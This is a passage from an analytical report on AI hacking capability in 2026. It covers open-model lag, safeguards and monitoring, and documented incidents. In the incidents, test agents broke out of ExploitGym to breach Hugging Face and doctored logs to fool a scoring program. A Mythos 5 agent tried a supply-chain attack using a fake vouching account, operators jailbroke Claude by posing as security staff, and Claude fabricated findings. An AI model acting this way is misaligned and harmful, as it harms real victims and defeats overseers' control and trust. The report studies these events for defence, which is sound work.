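| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. In its study of hacking time horizons, Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, an earlier model, was 5.7 months behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it compared general capability, not just hacking.

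A lag in months corresponds to a difference in ability. If open models stay *L* months behind closed ones, and the closed models' time horizon doubles every *d* months, then the open models' horizon is 2^(−*L*/*d*) times as long. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that is about 55% as long for a four-month lag and about 36% for a seven-month lag. If the lag stays constant, the open models' horizon would also double every 4.7 months, so they would gain each ability later but improve at the same rate.

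### Why the measured lag could be wrong

Developers can tune a model to do well on the kinds of task in public tests, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open models can be "superficially quite strong" but worse at applying their skills to new problems. The longer lags on The Last Ones, a range where an agent has to combine many skills, fit this suspicion. AISI treats these lags as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

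The method also measures the lag on the day an open model is released, when it is shortest. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks when it was released in April. By June, just before GLM-5.2 replaced it as the best open model, it was about seven months behind. Because leading closed models come out months apart, a small change in an open model's score can also change which closed model it matches most closely. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are about three months apart, a large difference when the whole lag is four to seven months.

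Other errors make the lag look too long. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Anyone can also keep training an open model after its release. Wei and colleagues' gain of more than 40% from eight GPU-hours suggests that this could help an attacker considerably, though a similar gain may be harder to achieve with the much larger models of 2026.

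Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts would help if the cheaper model sometimes succeeded by luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

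### When open models could match the Astra models

The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to become comparable in capability to the Astra models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. The forecast is based on AISI's work, and the lag between leading and open models is now given as four to six months.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A lag of ten months, the longest AISI measured in 2025, would put it in September. The forecast would fail only if the lag exceeded 13 months.

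It could stretch that far if open developers keep up with steady progress but struggle to reproduce sudden jumps. AISI says its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and the Astra models have since made another. The Decoder raises the possibility that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its open model Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of American models. If open developers depend on such outputs, they may find it harder to copy a model that few people can use. But they could be working on the same improvements independently, and restricting the closed models would then do little to slow them.

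An amateur can't necessarily run an open model as soon as it is released. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 can run privately on eight H200s. These Nvidia data-centre chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up more than that, 1.4 terabytes, even at half a byte each. An amateur could rent the hardware or pay a hosting company, but that costs money and creates records.

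### What restricted access and safeguards can delay

A company that runs its own model can give different people different versions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber for defenders it had vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that this version responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra also has a public version with tighter safeguards and a more permissive one that approved security specialists can use under monitoring.

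Restrictions like these give defenders more time and deter the least committed attackers. In RAND's trial, half the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups, which slowed them down. More determined people get further. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected nearly all of the ordinary advanced requests but only 59% of OpenAI's deliberate attempts to trick it, though the two tests used different requests.

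Monitoring can deter attackers even when it doesn't block them. Saxe argues that criminals avoided the best agents because the provider could see what they were doing and might expose them later. This is plausible but hard to measure, and monitoring didn't deter everyone, since state operators used Claude in 2025.

People who would fail account checks can also gain access to a model if an approved customer illegally resells it. Resale weakens vetting more than monitoring, because the provider still runs the model and can spot the misuse and close the account. However, its records may identify only the reseller, and the buyers could move to another account.

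Controls outside the model, such as filters, don't work once a developer has published its parameters. Trained refusals stay with the model, and they can matter a lot. Axios reports that OpenAI offered defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer cyber filters, and it still responded to only 2% of the advanced requests. But AISI warns that anyone who holds the parameters can often reverse this training easily, and the open models it tested showed little resistance even before any such change. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

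The National Academies conclude that limits on access, distribution and exports of critical hardware may give defenders more time but are unlikely to be complete or lasting. Restricting one closed model helps defenders at most until an equally capable model appears without that restriction.

### The Last Ones, from Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

In April 2026 AISI reported that the restricted Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, a public model, also completed it about three weeks later, according to Aesop Academy (2026). That gap gives an idea of how soon unskilled attackers can gain the abilities of leading models.

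Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the model had finished the range in one of ten attempts. Moonshot planned to publish the parameters by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later did. An ability first seen in a restricted model was therefore available in an open one roughly three to four months later.

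The open release of Kimi K3 may have mattered more to attackers than the release of GPT-5.5. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, but the public versions have them enabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The lag looks longer when measured by Kimi K3's average progress. It reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier and never finished. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps, and by July the best closed models were averaging 28.5. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and demand more specialist knowledge, so the gap between 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts doesn't prove that it was better than Opus 4.6, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. It also doesn't prove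 that Kimi K3 was worse than Mythos Preview, because a model with a 30% success rate would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

The lag is somewhat longer on a second benchmark, CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models began solving some of the scenarios in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did so roughly half a year later, the first open model Irregular had tested that could. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage but never a whole scenario.

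Kimi K3 was much further behind on difficult exploits. It solved nothing on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and devices. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code through any of 41 flaws in a browser engine, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20. An amateur with Kimi K3 could therefore get help with a whole attack on a small, weakly defended network, but would still have needed someone else's exploit to get through an up-to-date browser.

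## AI agents that attacked real systems during tests

Restricting access to the best models gives some protection against criminals, but none against a leading model that attacks on its own during a test. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, AISI and elsewhere went beyond the limits of their tests and attacked real companies and people, though nobody had told them to. Their behaviour is unusually good evidence on whether such agents are crude or strategic, because no human chose the target or the plan.

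### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not yet know whose system it was.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI later invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

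*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took credentials for several internal services. They went from their first server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face says the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test.

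OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents. The dates below come from its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed |
| 27 June | Security staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it doesn't need to stop |
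| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI investigates |
| 7–8 July | The tests resume, and agents start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to its own agents |
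| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to connect the attack to the agents. That is about 16 times as long as the agents took to spread from one server to several groups of servers. The alert on 19 July came while agents were taking over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's investigators had also found an OpenAI address, so they might eventually have identified the source themselves.

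### What the agents gained by sharing

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, but they improvised a message board, where about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found and posted credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that exposed private data. After another agent repeated the attack and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in.

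When agents share their discoveries, a very unlikely attack can become likely. Suppose an attack needs four separate discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of making any given one. If the agents work alone, the chance that at least one of them makes all four is about one in 2.3 million. If they pool their discoveries, the group has a 97% chance (1 − 0.995^700) of making each one and about an 89% chance of making all four.

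The real gain was smaller than this, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. But Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached even with much more time. Running copies separately mostly lets an attacker hit more victims, but if the copies communicate, they can also get further into one victim's systems.

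### Whether speed was the main difference

Hugging Face's team thinks a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, and that the main difference was speed (Willison, 2026). The company says the later stages of the attack followed a standard pattern. The agents averaged one recorded action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of those actions failed. People could work at that rate for an hour, but few teams could keep it up for days when most attempts fail.

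This view is right about the overall shape of the attack but somewhat understates the technical skill involved. OpenAI counts at least two of the flaws in Hugging Face's systems as zero-days, and the agents had already found other zero-days in the software meant to contain them. Skilled people find zero-days too, but an unsophisticated attacker would normally rely on flaws that others had published.

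Speed and skill are also hard to separate. The agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers about a day and a half after they found the exposed credentials. The specialists in RAND's study of zero-days needed a median of 22 days to write an exploit after finding a flaw, although their targets were probably harder. A team that needed three weeks for each flaw might have given up on Hugging Face or never started. An agent that can test an idea in minutes can try many unpromising ones, and some will lead to discoveries that look like the work of a more skilled attacker.

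Hugging Face's defenders also used AI, which helped them notice the intrusion and reconstruct it in hours, when this would usually have taken days. The commercial models they tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

### Planning and blunders

The agents could plan. One of them, which had inherited its notes from an earlier agent with the same task, sent hundreds of assignments to others and at its most active accounted for about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It also had recruiters look for agents that had nearly used up their token budgets and persuade them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Agents reserved shared resources, asked one another to hold off, and vetoed plans.

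The agents' coordination often broke down. They overwrote one another's work, and one announced a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent, and some agents then began signing their messages.

The agents' worst mistake was to believe that a scoring program would check how they had got their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to ExploitGym, as Hugging Face had assumed. Hundreds of them spent days on the attack, although OpenAI's version made no such check and they could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

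The agents were also poor at staying hidden. They often worked around automatic security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found very few cases in which agents tried to hide from people, such as by giving a malicious file a dull and misleading description. The agents put far more effort into doctoring the records of their own work to deceive the scoring program. When Hugging Face locked them out, one remaining agent guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. It did not consider, as a careful intruder would have, that the defenders had noticed.

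The attack may have ended before the agents had done all they could. Many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the attack shut them down. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Such a review would be most likely to miss behaviour like subtle deception.

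Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of the laboratory. The worm revealed its presence by overloading the machines it infected, as OpenAI's agents did by overloading an internal service a week before they attacked Hugging Face. Unlike Morris, the agents mostly had not thought about concealment in advance.

### False identities at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an older one, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

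The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that a Mythos 5 agent found two software developers whose details happened to match names inside the range, and wrongly concluded that they were part of the exercise. The agent then proposed a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside to one developer's project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. If the developer had accepted the fix, the code could have reached other people who used the software.

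SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the attempt failed after a student at the University of Texas at Dallas examined the proposed change and warned the developer. The agent replaced the malicious code, said it had left that code in by accident after private testing, and kept pressing the developer to accept the fix. It then joined the discussion from a second account it had also created, posing as an independent user to vouch for the first.

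The student didn't realise he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in a safe environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the developer rejected it. Meanwhile, the agent had emailed malicious files to the developer and another programmer. When GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts, the agent appealed.

The agent chose a person to deceive, prepared a false identity, changed its story when someone challenged it, and invented a witness. It also considered starting again under a new name. These actions took strategic skill, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. Its judgement was much worse than its strategy. It picked an unrelated developer because of a coincidence, and the last version of its code would not have worked outside the range, although earlier versions could have harmed real users.

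AISI says vigilant people stopped the worst attempts, and thinks several attempts nearly succeeded. AISI's own monitoring triggered an alert only on 28 July, after three days. AISI then stopped the tests within about an hour.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. If both models were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large in GPT-5.6 Sol's favour would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure assumes independent runs, but some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, which made further misbehaviour easier.

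Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack on Hugging Face two weeks earlier, so the difference doesn't make it the safer model in general. During that attack, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. So OpenAI's agents broke into a company but did not deceive a stranger by email, while Anthropic's agent at AISI tried to deceive several strangers. Models can evidently differ in which kinds of attack they are willing to try, as well as in how good they are at them.

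### Simpler incidents

Most of that summer's other incidents were much simpler. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed credentials.

In one of these incidents, Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it to them. A fictional target's name also happened to match a real web address. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model exploited what appeared to be a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate it. The model apparently treated the site as part of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions at AISI were minor by comparison. It reused another agent's GitHub access, and it made files for an attack on the test range accessible from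 the public internet, though the attack failed.

### Scores on the three dimensions

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | Technical difficulty | Attack chain completed unaided | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | High, with several zero-days | Nearly all, from the test environment to private data | Mixed: good division of labour, mistaken purpose, little concealment from people |
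| Mythos 5 at AISI | Modest | Part, since the malicious code never got in | Mixed: inventive deception, wrong target |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Low | Little | Low |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Low | All of a short attack | Low, since the target was an accident |

None of these agents was a capable strategist, but the attacks in the two most serious cases weren't crude. The Hugging Face attack showed much more technical skill than strategic skill, as tests on simulated networks would suggest. In the AISI case, the deception was more impressive than the code. Both cases combined some technical skill with some strategic skill, which supports the argument that AI may not acquire the two in the same order as many human hackers do.

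The cases are little evidence for a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to attack. The agents did not wait for a good moment, and many openly wrote that their actions were out of bounds. But the cases don't rule out a treacherous turn, since an AI that was waiting would not have attacked during these tests.

Hidden actions are less likely to be missing from this record than from records of ordinary crime, because OpenAI and AISI had logs of what their agents did, including steps that no victim noticed. But both began their main investigations only after an alarm. AISI is now reviewing past tests for behaviour it may have missed. If the agents in those tests were more careful than the ones that set off alarms, the description of AI attackers as clever but clumsy will need to be revised.

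### Safeguards, impossible tasks and simulated targets

The main incidents seem unlikely to have been publicity stunts for the developers' new tools, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected this. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone had connected it with OpenAI, and in the AISI incident, the student and the developer had no stake in making Mythos 5 look powerful.

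A better objection is that the tests made bad behaviour unusually likely. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running during these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often a deployed model would attack someone, but a better guide to what attackers could do with a similar model, since they would also run it without safeguards.

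The tasks were also part of the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger budgets were also more likely to take part. At AISI, some Mythos 5 agents had received the wrong instructions, which made their task look unsolvable unless they went beyond its limits, but others with the right instructions behaved the same way.

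The agents looked for another way because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't explain why they were able to find one. Real operators will also give agents goals that can't be reached by the obvious route, such as breaking into a company that has fixed its known flaws. An agent that responds by looking for passwords elsewhere or deceiving a supplier would be useful to a criminal.

Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, argues from AISI's published instructions that the models found loopholes and broke no rules. This is fair for the AISI case, since AISI had not told its agents how they could use the internet or that they must not deceive people. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because ExploitGym instructed each agent to use only one particular flaw, and many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits.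 A few refused to take part, but over 90% of those active on the board during the main attack soon joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human or another outside party, but found none that did so.

The AISI agents may not have known that their targets were real. They sometimes referred to the real world in their reasoning and sometimes treated everything as part of the exercise, and AISI has not determined which they believed. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging the agents' intentions, because deceiving a character in a game is not the same as deceiving a person. It matters much less for judging their ability, because the student was real and the agent's false witness made him doubt himself. The uncertainty also makes the agents' carelessness harder to interpret. An agent that thinks it is in an exercise has little reason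 to hide from the police or worry about a victim's security team, so the same model might be more careful if it knew that the attack was real.

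## What attackers using AI have been seen to do

At OpenAI and AISI, agents attacked real systems without being told to. Spies and criminals have been instructing agents to attack such systems since at least 2025. In the cases companies and governments have described, people nearly always chose the victims and the purpose, while AI did a growing share of the technical work. Most of these attacks used familiar methods, but in 2026 a few relied on previously undocumented flaws.

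### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

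Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators named a target and got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security staff testing defences. Claude then explored the target's systems, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

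If people did only 10–20% of the work, each could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions as they could by hand. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

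The group relied mostly on standard, freely available security tools, and its own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. The attack was therefore new in how much of it an AI carried out, but not in its technical difficulty. The operators set the strategy. They may also have planned for the long term, since Anthropic found signs that they passed their access on to other teams.

Outsiders can check very little of this account, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other investigators could look for. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person can type that fast, but ordinary scanning software can run even faster, so speed alone doesn't show how much judgement Claude exercised. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, which gives it a reason to make AI attacks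 sound advanced. But parts of the report are embarrassing for the company, and the invented results make Claude look less capable. The general division of labour seems credible, but the 80–90% figure is only a rough estimate.

### Spies, criminals and a lone activist

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that attackers of every kind it investigated now worked in much the same way as the 2025 group.

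| Attackers | Targets | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Chose targets and refined the automated workflows | Ran much of the deception and theft, and rebuilt malicious software that security products had detected |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Directed the work and took part in some intrusions | Searched for zero-days around the clock |
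| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Set general goals and demanded payment | Found its way around unfamiliar systems and copied data |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Chose targets and managed the agents | Helped write an exploit, explored systems and checked findings |

The activist's case is the best evidence of how much skill AI can add. In spring 2026 the activist worked alone for a month, using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so other people paid for the computing. With Claude's help, the activist wrote an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and used it on at least four sites. In another attack, the activist took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. The activist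 also tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would let the activist back in. That takes some forethought, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the idea was the activist's or Claude's.

These cases are good evidence that a moderately skilled person can now do the work of a team. The activist built custom tools and ran a team of agents, and one of the two students had been an intern at a security company. The cases are weaker evidence about complete beginners, so they don't quite show, as Anthropic concludes, that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic makes a narrower point from 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the riskiest users were distinguished by orchestration, meaning how well they got agents and tools to work together, and no longer by technical skill. Orchestration is also a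 skill, although other people can package it as software.

The Chinese-speaking group did more technically advanced work. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab. Malicious users were therefore finding new vulnerabilities with AI by the summer of 2026 at the latest. Yet some of the group's actual intrusions began with weak or stolen passwords, as one would expect from the least-effort argument.

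The Russian-speaking spies made the most strategic use of AI. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with other reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29. The group broke into companies that run guest internet access for hotels so that it could reach particular officials and drone makers. People seem to have planned this indirect approach. AI agents handled part of the concealment. When a security product detected the group's malicious software, the agents changed and retested it until the product no longer detected it.

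These spies had automated one part of stealth, getting files past security products. That part gives immediate feedback because a product either flags a file or doesn't. An attacker gets no such feedback when a human analyst wonders why an account is copying a whole mailbox.

In another case in the report, a Russian-speaking criminal found a way into one AI company's systems and then tried much the same approach on about 30 others within four days. The criminal's real aim was to use a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but more than a dozen attempts failed. AI made it easy to repeat a successful attack, but apparently didn't help enough against the better-defended target. This is only one case, and Anthropic was reporting on its own defences.

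All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. Attackers therefore used weaker models than those in the most impressive tests, which partly explains why real attacks look less advanced. Anthropic also says it selected the most notable cases, so typical misuse was presumably cruder.

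### Artex and the autumn attacks

By the autumn of 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own systems for running agents. That summer, a Chinese security engineer had published Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers were misusing it by August.

*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) summarises an FBI warning from 13 November. Both criminals and states were using Artex, which let people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The attackers mostly ran cheap Chinese models that rarely refused requests.

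The engineer withdrew Artex on 8 October, but by then other people had copies, as had happened with the source code of Mirai. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the withdrawal. Security researchers run some of these panels, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but it shows that the withdrawal did not stop Artex from spreading.

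The known victims include financial institutions in Japan and South Korea. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, says attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from the South Korean institutions. It doesn't give the attackers' nationality. In a supply-chain attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise, intruders tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed attackers for it.

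Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal access keys for AI models and then used the stolen keys to run the search for more. Such an operation has little reason to give up on unpromising targets, because its victims pay for the computing.

Another attacker paid for the computing but still spent very little. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into over 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. They got into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for about $5,000 in total, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success. If a break-in is worth more than $50 on average, the hacker makes money even without choosing targets carefully. The value of these break-ins is unknown, since getting into a website is only the first step in most crimes.

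The operators in these cases needed to give their agents very little guidance. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that the security company CrowdStrike studied. The attacker named the organisation and asked the agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a familiar kind of flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. Many of these groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

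These agents also made some strategic choices. Greig reports that Artex agents have worked out which organisations trust one another and broken in through a weakly protected supplier. As in the intrusion that Dragos investigated, people set the general aim and the model contributed part of the plan.

### The attack on the European Commission

The most prominent victim was the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days. A spokesman called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign", and POLITICO reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified Artex.

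Ten days without a payroll system doesn't show that the attacker was powerful, because the Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution. It found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff broadly, knew of no ransom demand, and gave no motive. The attacker could have been a vandal, a criminal who failed, or a spy who wanted one particular file and got it. Nobody can judge how good the attacker's strategy was without knowing the goal.

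### Whether attacks increased

On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) said much the same on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

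These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier ones compared all attacks with the surge in newly found flaws, whereas the NCSC was describing only attacks that used AI. AI-assisted attacks could rise sharply while the total stayed about the same, if they replaced other attacks. Attacks also take time to become public. The Commission confirmed the attack against it four weeks after detection, and only once journalists had reported it. The lack of an observed rise in September is therefore weak evidence about what attackers were doing that month.

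Neither the NCSC's announcement nor the FBI's warnings gives a count of incidents, so they can't be used to estimate a growth rate. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Compared with people, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run.

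The NCSC's account differs from Anthropic's cases, in which attackers did find new flaws. Anthropic chose its most notable cases from around the world, while the NCSC was describing what organisations had reported to it. Both accounts can be accurate if a few groups search for new flaws and many more use free software to attack old ones.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice from 5 December, says that the attackers quickly chain together several minor configuration errors to gain an administrator's rights. A human intruder might not bother to test hundreds of small errors for a useful combination. This kind of progress lets an agent complete longer chains of steps, even though no single step is more difficult. Despite its title, the notice describes behaviour that is mostly fast and persistent rather than brilliant.

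The agents are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but detection helps only if defenders react before the intruder has finished. The NCSC warns that future tools could be harder to detect if their developers prioritize stealth.

### How investigators recognise an AI attack

Sometimes there is direct evidence that an attacker used AI. Anthropic has logs of what its models did, and the FBI says that Artex may leave its own name in a victim's records. In other cases, investigators infer the use of AI from the attacker's behaviour. The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords as signs of AI use.

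Ordinary automated tools can produce some of the same signs. Suppose AI agents carry out 20 of 100 intrusions, and 90% of those 20 show the signs. If 20% of the other 80 also show them, investigators who rely on these signs will label 34 intrusions as AI attacks, 16 of them wrongly. When the founder of the coding platform OpenCode described an attack in October, he stressed that an AI had been trying to get in "non-stop" for 48 hours. Forlini reports the case as an autonomous AI attack, but persistence alone wouldn't establish that, because a conventional program can also run without stopping.

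Publicity makes such mistakes more likely. In mid-November, a series of failures hit Microsoft's office software, American air traffic and several large banks just as the FBI published its alert. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the failures with Artex, and several turned out to have technical causes.

The opposite error, failing to recognize an AI attacker, would matter more for judging how advanced AI attackers have become. An agent that worked slowly and quietly would show none of the FBI's signs, and Anthropic would see it only if it ran on Claude. The published cases can establish that noisy AI attackers exist and have become more common, but they provide very little evidence about quiet ones.

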